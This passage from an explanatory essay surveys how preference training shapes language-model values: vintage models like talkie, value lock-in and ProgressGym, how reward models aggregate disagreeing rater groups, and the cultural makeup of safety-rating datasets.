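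These models often express attitudes very different from those of a current chatbot. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences and had talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete them with a verdict and a reason. In the completions they selected, talkie called both the death penalty for murder and spanking a child who misbehaves "justifiable". It described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The two models gave opposite verdicts on 10 of the 12 questions, which included contraception, premarital sex and paid work for married women.

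The researchers had looked for contested subjects, so this does not mean that the models would disagree about five sixths of all moral questions. When the researchers sampled talkie repeatedly, its answers on spanking and euthanasia fell on both sides.

*TimeCapsule* (2026) examines word associations rather than verdicts. In its Victorian model, "progress" is close to "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while in a modern model it is closer to "improvement", "invention" and "machine". *TimeCapsule* argues that RLHF towards present-day ethics would make a historical model useless for studying how people once justified empire. The offensive associations are evidence for a historian, but the developer of a public chatbot has good reason to train them away.

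### Who wrote the old texts

Yakura and colleagues warn against treating talkie's verdicts as an opinion poll from 1930, because literate people with links to publishers and institutions left far more text than anyone else. People who wrote nothing have no direct influence on the model, however common their opinions were. Archives preserved some of the text, and libraries scanned some of what survived. Printed text also records what people were willing to say in public, which may differ from what they thought or did.

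Luo and colleagues added parliamentary debates, court records and pamphlets to TypewriterLM's training text for variety, but 97.7% of the text comes from one collection of digitised books from Harvard Library. A sample of published authors whose books a rich university collected is at least as narrow as the undergraduate samples that Henrich and colleagues criticised in psychology.

*Chronologic* (2026), by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, describes the written record as a biased sample of past behaviour and warns that compressing it into one model may blur the differences between writers. The paper notes that people in 1876 disagreed with each other as much as people do now. Its benchmark of 866 questions, drawn from English texts of 1831 to 1930, therefore usually specifies whose view the model should give. One question asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western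 education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have answered in 1922. The historian credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a British colonial report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. Both are real opinions from the period, so a model that had learned only the period's average view could not tell which to give.

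In one test, Underwood and colleagues checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to the authentic answer than to the wrong ones. On questions that call for a short passage from a particular point of view, talkie did so 25% of the time, compared with 14% for an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web. Each question had three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would succeed roughly 13% to 25% of the time. Training on old text clearly helped, but talkie was still poor at distinguishing between 19th-century viewpoints. When the models had to write their own answers, the best commercial models did better than talkie.

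Outside evidence on what people believed in 1930 is scarce because the American polling company Gallup began asking its questions only in 1935. Yakura and colleagues took eight of their questions and compared talkie's answers with the earliest available polls, which date from the 1930s to the 1960s. Talkie's answers matched the majority opinion on five of the eight, while random guessing would match four on average. The comparison neither confirms nor rules out that talkie's answers resemble the views of the general public, especially as opinion may have changed between 1930 and the polls.

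### A present-day judge for a 1930 model

A model trained only on old books continues text and does not hold a conversation. To train talkie to converse, Levine and colleagues started with questions and answers extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias published before 1931, because modern chatbot replies would have taught it modern facts and manners.

This was not enough to make talkie follow instructions well, so they moved on to preference training. Talkie generated responses to new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. They then used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely without fitting a separate reward model. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and a second modern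 model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Talkie's developers concede that "reinforcement learning with AI feedback inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in numbered lists, like an article on a modern website. The developers hope eventually to use vintage models as judges. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, notes that another vintage model, Mr. Chatterbox, needed modern models to write its practice conversations too.

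The lists are a change of style, and nobody has shown that the judge also changed talkie's moral views. The judge's task was to rate how well talkie followed instructions, which didn't explicitly include marking down old-fashioned opinions. But a judge may well rate a reply as less helpful when the opinion in it is repellent by the judge's standards. A simple test would be to give talkie Yakura's 12 sentences before and after preference training. The existing results can't settle the question, because the paper describes its version of talkie as untuned in one appendix and as instruction-tuned in another.

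Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM. Every answer in its training examples could use only words from a particular passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any answer that broke the rule. This keeps out modern vocabulary, but some present-day judgment still gets in, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples and a modern language model ranked the candidates to decide which to keep.

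### ProgressGym and its three tasks

Talkie's makers treat present-day values as a contaminant. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worry instead that AI might make those values permanent. People now use language models as assistants, teachers and even romantic partners, and a model with opinions can change its users' beliefs. Developers train these models on present-day text and ratings, which include whatever moral mistakes most people currently share. If the models then pass those mistakes back to much of the population, society may find it harder to outgrow them. Qiu and colleagues call this value lock-in, and give the abolition of slavery as an example of the kind of change it could prevent.

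They argue that models should learn how values change over time, and they built ProgressGym to test methods for this. They collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to train two models for each of nine centuries, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. A set of 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews turns each model's values into 19 numbers, so that a program can calculate how similar two models are. There are three tasks:

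- **Follow.** An AI system moves through the centuries, questioning each century's stand-in. It scores well if its values stay close to those of the current century.
- **Predict.** The system gets the same kind of information but scores better for being close to later centuries.
- **Coevolve.** The system's outputs also become training data for the stand-in, so each influences the other. The score depends on whether the stand-in's values end up further along the path that history took, or fall behind it.

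The scoring rule for Predict shows what the benchmark counts as progress. At each step, the system receives

$$\sum_{m} \max_{k \ge m} \text{similarity}(\text{system}, \text{century } k)$$

For each century, the rule finds the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up these values. Suppose there are three centuries, with a similarity of 0.8 between neighbours and 0.6 between the first and last. A system identical to the first century scores 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. One identical to the second scores 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8, and one identical to the third scores 3, the maximum.

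Later values therefore always count as better. This is reasonable for slavery, but it assumes that history has moved in the right direction. If a society became crueller, its later values would still count as better. A system that simply holds 21st-century values throughout also gets the maximum score. The benchmark can test whether a method would have anticipated today's values, but it can't reward a method for finding mistakes in them.

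The stand-ins are also not vintage models in the strict sense. Qiu and colleagues took Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern data, and trained it further on historical text, so the 13th-century version may have kept many 21st-century assumptions. Training a separate model from scratch for each century would avoid this, but far too little text survives from the earliest centuries.

### Whether preference data freezes values

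The simplest version of the worry is that a preference dataset records one period's judgments and a model trained on it keeps repeating them. An obvious reply is that developers often replace their models and data. Anthropic's 16 principles date from 2022, for example, and the company had published an entirely new constitution by January 2026.

The survey figures suggest that this reply is mostly right about ordinary drift. The share of Australians who value obedience in children fell by 21 percentage points over nearly four decades, or a little over half a point a year. If raters' choices changed at the same pace, a three-year-old dataset would be off by less than two points. Canadian acceptance of homosexuality rose faster, but still only by about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale every three years. Raters differ from each other by much more than this in any one year.

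Current models lag somewhat behind changes in values. Daryani and colleagues asked four of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to estimate how people in each country would answer the survey. On average, the estimates most resembled a wave 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's most recent one, which was itself several years old in most countries. The models also understated change when asked about particular years. In the ten countries whose answers had moved steadily, they reproduced between 45% and 68% of the movement. They reproduced a country's reversal in only 4 of 24 cases, where a case counted if the estimates turned sharply and showed at least half the real movement.

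The models' descriptions of countries' values lag by only about one survey wave. This lag can't be attributed to preference data in particular, because the models learn about countries mainly from a large body of text, much of it old. A model may also describe a country's values inaccurately without holding those values itself.

Replacing a dataset does less good if a model supplies the new labels. Suppose a developer discards its 2023 ratings and has a model produce new ones in 2026. If that model learned its preferences from the 2023 ratings, the new dataset will reflect much of the same judgment despite its later date. Talkie's numbered lists show how easily a judge's habits pass to another model, even when developers try to prevent it. A developer could detect outdated preferences in a judge by regularly comparing its choices with those of new human raters.

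Lock-in also requires models to change what people value, and the evidence that they do is less clear. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in the United States and United Kingdom talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral verdicts, typically for 22 minutes. Talkie users lowered their rating of how much people 100 years ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the GPT-5.5 group's rating barely moved. But talkie users were not measurably more likely to report reconsidering their own values. One short session, with effects measured only minutes later, is a weak test of what years of daily use might do.

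The deepest part of the objection is that a whole society may be wrong at once, and replacing the data frequently does not solve this. In a society where most free people accepted slavery, new ratings collected from them every year would still have favoured it. Qiu and colleagues therefore regard following values as a first step and want models to anticipate improvements. But someone would have to decide which changes are improvements, and the survey shows no common trend to extend, since Australia and Pakistan have moved in opposite directions on obedience. A more modest aim is to avoid suppressing views that may later prevail. Abolitionists were once a minority, and a reward model fitted to everyone's choices would have scored their answers below the majority's, however recent the data.

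## What one reward model does with groups that disagree

Minorities today are in the same position as the abolitionists, because an ordinary reward model gives each response one score, whoever is asking. Take the daughter's dilemma again, with response X in favour of the job abroad and response Y in favour of going home to her ill mother. Suppose raters in group A choose X 90% of the time, raters in group B choose it 20% of the time, and 70% of the raters come from A. The pooled share of choices for X is

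$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives X a reward 0.80 higher than Y's, because ln(0.69/0.31) is about 0.80. It would put X ahead by 2.20 if fitted to A's choices alone, and Y ahead by 1.39 if fitted to B's alone, so the pooled reward describes neither group's preference. If the developer hired fewer than about 43% of the raters from A, Y would have the higher reward, even with each group's preferences unchanged.

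Reinforcement learning can turn this modest lead into near certainty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that ideal training multiplies each response's original probability by e<sup>kr</sup>, where r is the response's reward and k increases as the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. If the model is equally likely to give X or Y at first, it ends up giving X 69% of the time with k = 1 and 98% of the time with k = 5. At k = 5, the members of B would almost always get the response they usually reject.

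*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Error explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. Yet the major public datasets have only one rater per example or reduce several raters' choices to a single label.

### Strength of feeling

A choice between two responses doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one to the other. Suppose 60% of users value X at 1 and Y at 0.9, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. If everyone picks the response they value more, X wins 60% of the choices and the reward model gives it the higher reward. But the average value of X is only 0.60, while that of Y is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. If everyone got Y instead of X, each user in the majority would lose 0.1 and each user in the minority would gain 1.

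*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic case. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Most users get slightly better answers, but some poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

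Collecting more comparisons would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always tell from comparisons alone which response has the higher average value. Suppose instead that the 60% majority values X at 1 and Y at 0, while the 40% minority values X at 0.9 and Y at 1. The votes are still 60 to 40, but now X has the higher average value, 0.96 against 0.40. A developer who sees only the votes cannot tell the two populations apart.

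Some information about preference strength survives if people who care less also choose less consistently. Suppose the 60% of the first population who barely prefer X pick it only 80% of the time, while the others always pick Y. X then wins 48% of the choices, so Y gets the higher reward.

Whether strong feelings should count for more is also debatable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Adding up values also assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's.

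### A voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as a rater's group. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such choices ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count here is its average chance of being chosen over each of the other responses.

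The proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out, is short. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response must equal its actual average win rate:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate must also have a higher reward.

A response's win rate depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose a third response, Z, tells the daughter that a good child would not even ask. Members of A always reject it. Members of B find it harsh, but most of them still prefer it to X.

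| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Pooled (70% A, 30% B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X over Y | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| X over Z | 100% | 33% | 80% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 67% | 90% |

If the developer collects all three comparisons equally often, X has a Borda count of (0.69 + 0.80)/2 = 0.745 and Y has (0.31 + 0.90)/2 = 0.605. If the candidate responses instead include five slightly reworded versions of Z, X's count becomes (0.69 + 5 × 0.80)/6 = 0.782 and Y's becomes (0.31 + 5 × 0.90)/6 = 0.802. Y now has the higher reward, although 69% of choices between X and Y still favour X. The extra copies of Z give more weight to comparisons with Z, which Y wins more often than X does.

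Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours, but the developer must first decide how similar two responses have to be to count as neighbours. No weighting can help with an answer that is missing from the candidate responses.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. In the example with a single version of Z, X's count falls to 0.665 and Y's rises to 0.685 if members of B never choose X over anything and always choose Y over Z. The 30% minority then gets the result it prefers, provided that the majority keeps answering honestly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a proposed defence, the "Median-of-MLEs", which uses a median of fitted models to make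 manipulation less worthwhile.

Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour a compromise that most people find acceptable over a response that some love and others hate. That may suit a chatbot with a very wide audience, though critics say it favours bland answers. Pooling also does little harm when the disagreement is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the rewards rank responses correctly by average value if the noise affects every response in the same way and has an ordinary distribution.

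Many developers take a majority vote among several raters before fitting the reward model. With three raters per comparison, drawn at random from the pool, X would win 77% of the labels instead of 69%, and the reward gap would grow from 0.80 to 1.22. With very many raters, X would win every label and B's choices would have no effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

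These results assume that the reward model can set each response's score independently. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all responses, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make a simple reward model rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better. The proof relies on specially constructed cases and doesn't show how often this happens.

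### The loss to the average user

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how badly a method can serve users on average. They write that RLHF fits the reward of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everybody's choices. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average value any model could achieve divided by the average value the trained model achieves. In the example where the votes favour X but the average favours Y, always giving X has a distortion of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.57.

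Their model assumes that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry formula, with a number β for how reliably people choose what they value more. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

for some population. At β = 1, people choose a response they value at 1 over one they value at 0 about 73% of the time, and the unavoidable distortion is only 1.08. At β = 5 they do so 99% of the time, and it is 2.53. More reliable choices make the problem worse because weak and strong preferences then produce the same votes.

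RLHF can do about twice as badly as this limit when β is large, even if nothing restricts how far training moves the model from its starting point. Developers do restrict this, and the worst case can then grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback always stays within the limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head votes, without fitting rewards.

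*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier paper, gives a more favourable account of RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses the model gives before RLHF. This mismatch could arise if, for example, a developer reuses comparisons of another model's outputs. When the two match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The paper concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down merely because users differ.

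That is good for the average user but not necessarily for group B, because a model can achieve nearly the highest possible average while giving a minority an answer it dislikes every time.

### Experiments with American and German raters

The best evidence on how these choices affect real models comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026). In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They scored each response from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. Raters of the same response gave different scores in about 85% of cases, though this counts differences as small as one point.

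In Ali and colleagues' study, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression that measures changes in odds, so they probably overstate the differences between the groups. If half of the women gave a response at least a certain toxicity score, odds 18% lower would mean that about 45% of men did. The regression also included country, but all the effects they highlight concern gender, age, politics or ethnicity.

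They then trained seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups, using direct preference optimization. GPT-4o mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and using white rather than Black participants' ratings raised it by 4.6. This is probably because conservative and Black participants had already rated the original responses higher, so training on their ratings changed the models less.

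The way the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than the raters' gender did.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | 24.2 points |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 points |
| Take the majority vote | 15.8 points |
| Use only the first rater | 14.6 points |
| Use only responses on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Some of the benefit may come from having more data, since each response had about three raters and full agreement was rare. But averaging, which also leaves one rating per response, worked almost as well as keeping them all, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

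Other design choices also had large effects. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 for yes-or-no ratings. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 15.9 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own responses with each other, reduced it by only 2.0 points.

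These experiments don't show that the less toxic models served everyone better. The judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but using one judge assumes a single standard of toxicity, and the raters disagreed about that standard. Agreement within each demographic group was also low, so a model trained on women's ratings did not reflect a single view shared by women. Both countries are also WEIRD, so we can infer little from these results about how large the effects would be across more distant cultures.

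### Remedies and what they cost

The daughter's dilemma shows what different policies would achieve. The table counts how many people would get the response they would have chosen.

| What the model does | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives X to everyone | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Gives X at random 69% of the time | 65% | 39% | 57% |
| Gives X at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
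| Gives X to A and Y to B | 90% | 80% | 87% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution can be a sign to the developer that a hidden factor is dividing the raters. The researchers tested this on Anthropic data in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The share of variation the model could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected the conflict without labels showing which instruction applied to which comparison.

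They also tried judging each response by the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Their most cautious version did so 13% of the time, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Predicting a range without this caution didn't help. Caution makes sense when one group of raters is checking for danger. With the daughter's question, however, each of X and Y has a group that dislikes it, so caution could penalise both and favour an answer that avoids the question.

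*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models the strength of preferences as a distribution. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training could produce a good overall average that hid poor results for smaller groups, such as people with less common levels of education. The paper's method improved the average across groups without needing to know who belonged to which. But it allows preferences to vary only in strength, not in direction, so it cannot represent A preferring X while B prefers Y.

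**Separate rewards for each group**, which give X to A and Y to B, do best in the table, but the developer has to know each user's group. Groups also overlap. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and most datasets would have very few raters for each.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, offer a way round this second difficulty. Their algorithm learns a mix of responses for each group and blends the mixes for people who belong to several. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. A distortion of 1 means that a group does as well as it would with its best fixed mix of coffees, and higher values are worse. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with the new method, 1.12 with coffees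 chosen at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning on the whole population's pooled preferences. Nash learning was therefore worse than random choice for the worst-served group, even though it raised the average for the population.

The researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings and picked the groups after looking at some of the data, so the benefit might be smaller elsewhere. The method also requires each person's group membership, both in training and in use. People may not mind telling a coffee shop that they have children, but they would probably mind more if a chatbot asked about their ethnicity or religion before answering a question like the daughter's. Even with that information, a chatbot that gave Y to everyone in B would still be wrong for the fifth of B's choices that favour X.

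Halpern and colleagues describe an approach that needs no group labels. The developer fits several reward models that together reproduce the observed split, so that about 69% of them favour X. The developer can then pick one at random for each conversation, which preserves the variety of views across many conversations. As the table shows, fewer people would get the response they want this way than if everyone got X.

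Xu and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a method that optimises for the group the model serves worst. In the daughter's case, the fairest outcome by this standard is to give X half the time, which raises B from 20% to 50% but lowers A from 90% to 50%. The split would be the same even if B were only 1% of the population, so a very small group can make the outcome much worse for everyone else. The result also depends on who counts as a group, since any division leaves some people in the minority within their own group.

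Nash learning, one example of an explicit voting rule, can handle cyclic preferences, which no reward model can represent by giving each response a single score. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Nash learning can then give each response a third of the time. Unlike the Borda count, it is also unaffected by exact copies of a response. But when one response beats every other, Nash learning always gives that response unless the developer limits how far training can move the model. In the daughter's example, it would give X to everyone, which doesn't help B.

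A developer who chooses a voting rule openly still has to decide what the rule should achieve. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* treats aims such as the highest average value, resistance to manipulation and a limit on harm as different choices from the same set of possible outcomes. Some of these aims need better data than one comparison per rater, which can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is deeply divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell them apart under fairly mild conditions. In the daughter's example, if everyone chose X 69% of the time, two independent answers from the same person would match 57% of the time. With groups A and B, they would match 78% of the time.

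**Personalisation.** A developer can also estimate a separate reward for each user from a handful of their choices, usually by assuming that each person's preferences combine a few common patterns. This avoids assigning people their group's average view. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. If a user's past choices suggest that she belongs to B, the model might never mention that she could take the job and arrange care for her mother.

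Personalisation can't settle questions that need one answer for everyone. The village with the poisoned well must either punish the man or not, even if each villager has a personalised chatbot. For such cases, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue one ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. When no single decision is needed, a model can present several answers together. It could set out the case for X and the case for Y and let the daughter decide, though the reply would be longer and less direct.

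### Reward models that know the culture

Another approach is to use one reward model but tell it which culture the user comes from. This works only if the model can predict what members of that culture would find appropriate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested this ability with 8,576 questions covering ten cultures. For each question, the reward model had to pick the one appropriate response out of four. The best model averaged 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Models did well on safety questions and worst on questions about values.

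To find out what the scores depended on, the researchers altered responses from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish parts of the test. In one version they changed the central cultural content but kept the name of the culture. In the others they kept the content but either removed the name, changed the language or rephrased the sentences. If a reward model scores responses on their cultural content, its scores should change a lot in the first version and hardly at all in the others.

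The best models did this, but most of the models examined reacted more to the name, language or phrasing than to the content. Training a chatbot against one of these weaker reward models could teach it to mention a culture by name without giving better advice. An answer to the daughter might begin with a remark about the importance of family in her country and then give the same advice it would give anyone else.

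Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by training reward models to write down criteria suited to the culture before judging. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 62.6% to 78.8% on their test and overtook much larger models. But a response counts as correct on the test if it matches reference material about the culture, and the questions about values come from the World Values Survey. A reward model could therefore get a perfect score by learning the typical view in each country, while still combining the conflicting views of people within that country.

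## Safety ratings and the people who give them

A reward model learns from the judgments of the people its developer hires. In the early years of RLHF, developers published some information about these raters. OpenAI reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that its raters had varied backgrounds but were more likely to be white and American.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired their raters through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most of the raters spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Applicants took a test of how well they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. Selecting for agreement makes ratings more consistent but removes some of the disagreement a wider group would have shown. Even so, two raters agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. To save money, the researchers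 had a single rater judge most comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked how much the result depended on particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. Replacing some raters with others from the same suppliers would therefore have changed little, but the test can't show whether people elsewhere, such as in Lagos or Lima, would have agreed.

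Anthropic's raters were also a small group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes about 30 regular workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from the American workforce of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of a week's comparisons, because they took on more work and their pay rewarded speed. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 Americans to provoke a model into harmful answers. Two thirds of them had a degree, twice the national share, and about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Because some raters contribute far more than others, a list of raters' backgrounds can give a misleading picture of whose judgments are in a dataset.

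Outsiders know less about who rates responses for today's leading models, whose developers keep their human data private. Public datasets often leave out the same information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that stressful working conditions change what raters prefer, but note that the available datasets don't reliably identify raters and seldom record their workload. Saakyan and colleagues found 1,062 candidates by searching conference proceedings and the citations of well-known safety datasets. Only eight reported both the raters' demographic characteristics and a country of birth, residence or nationality.

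### Offensive comments in 21 countries

The largest of the eight is D3CODE. Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries and asked each to rate how offensive 40 social media comments were (*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, 2024). Participants also filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (whether people get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

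Ratings differed significantly between regions, even after the researchers accounted for gender, age and socio-economic status. They differed whether or not participants had read a definition of "offensive", so a vague question is probably not the main cause. Differences in moral concerns, especially care and purity, explained part of the regional variation. Participants' own moral concerns predicted their ratings better than their country's average did. Two people in different countries who both care strongly about purity may therefore agree more often than two people in the same country who differ on it.

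This suggests that developers could learn more from a rater's answers to a short moral questionnaire than from the rater's nationality. Saakyan and colleagues object that collecting every rater's values is expensive and hard to do at scale. The link between values and ratings may also be weaker than it looks, because someone who gives strong answers to every question will score high on both the questionnaire and the comments.

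The comments were more likely to cause disagreement than those in ordinary rating work. Half came from a sample selected because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them, and another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. The choice of participants probably reduced disagreement. All of them said they read and wrote English well, so they may have had more in common with each other than the general populations of their countries do.

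### Culture compared with age, gender and ethnicity

People born in different countries may also differ in age, gender or ethnicity, so a gap between countries could come from any of these. To separate them, Saakyan and colleagues used a multilevel model, a regression that also allows for differences between individual raters and between items. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that rater i gives to item j as

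$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \text{average} + \text{demographics}_i + \text{zone}_i + u_i + v_j + \text{remainder}_{ij}$$

Here zone is the rater's cultural zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map, u is how strict that rater is in general, and v is how harmful raters in general find the item. The researchers fitted the model with and without the zone and tested whether including it improved the fit by more than chance would. They also measured how much including the zone reduced the unexplained variance in strictness between raters.

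| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Variance between raters explained by zone, beyond demographics | Significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3CODE | Offensive comments | 4,309 | 4.8% | Yes |
| Severity | Kinds of harmful content | 1,416 | 3.2% | Yes |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1.1% | Yes |
| CREHate | Hateful posts | 1,039 | 1.1% | Yes |
| DIVE | Generated images | 636 | None | No |
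| NLPositionality | Hateful posts | 505 | 2.1% | No |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 18.5% | Yes |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 6.5% | Yes |

Knowing a rater's zone improved prediction in six of the eight datasets. Data problems may explain the two exceptions. In NLPositionality, 97% of raters belonged to one zone. All the raters in DIVE lived in the United Kingdom or United States, and their ethnicity may already have provided much of the information that their country of birth could add.

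The effect is real but small. On average, zone explained 4.6% of the variance between raters beyond demographics, or 5.1% when the model left demographics out. The 4.6% average falls to 2.7% without CulturalFrames, where raters from each culture judged a different set of images, making it hard to tell whether the raters were stricter or the pictures more stereotyped. In D3CODE, raters' general strictness accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ratings, so a rater's zone explains about 1% of the total.

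Particular zones can still differ noticeably. D3CODE raters in the African-Islamic zone scored comments 0.49 points higher on average than those in the Confucian zone. Individuals within a zone differed by more than that, with a standard deviation of about 0.64. A random rater from the African-Islamic zone would therefore be stricter than one from the Confucian zone about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the zones did not differ.

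D3CODE also shows how pooling countries can hide a difference. In English-speaking countries, women rated the comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did. In the Confucian zone, women rated them 0.28 points less offensive than men did. Across all 21 countries, the difference was only 0.03. A developer who used American figures to adjust Japanese ratings for gender would make the Japanese ratings less accurate. Saakyan and colleagues did not find such reversals in the other seven datasets, but only D3CODE had balanced age and gender within each zone.

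The 5% figure reflects only whether people in one zone give higher ratings in general. If people in one zone are more offended by insults to religion and people in another by insults to gay people, their average ratings could be identical even though they disagree about many comments. That disagreement would be part of the model's remainder. A zone could also have a higher average simply because its members use the upper part of the scale more freely.

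### Items that only one group finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into the four cultural quadrants to find disagreements about particular items. They call an item culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. On most rating scales, they counted any score above the lowest as a vote for "unsafe", so even mild discomfort counted.

One example from D3CODE is an angry comment asking how long the Roman Catholic Church will take "to wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, while all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. The procedure works as follows:

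1. It starts by assuming that, in each quadrant, any share of people from 0% to 100% is equally likely to find the comment unsafe.
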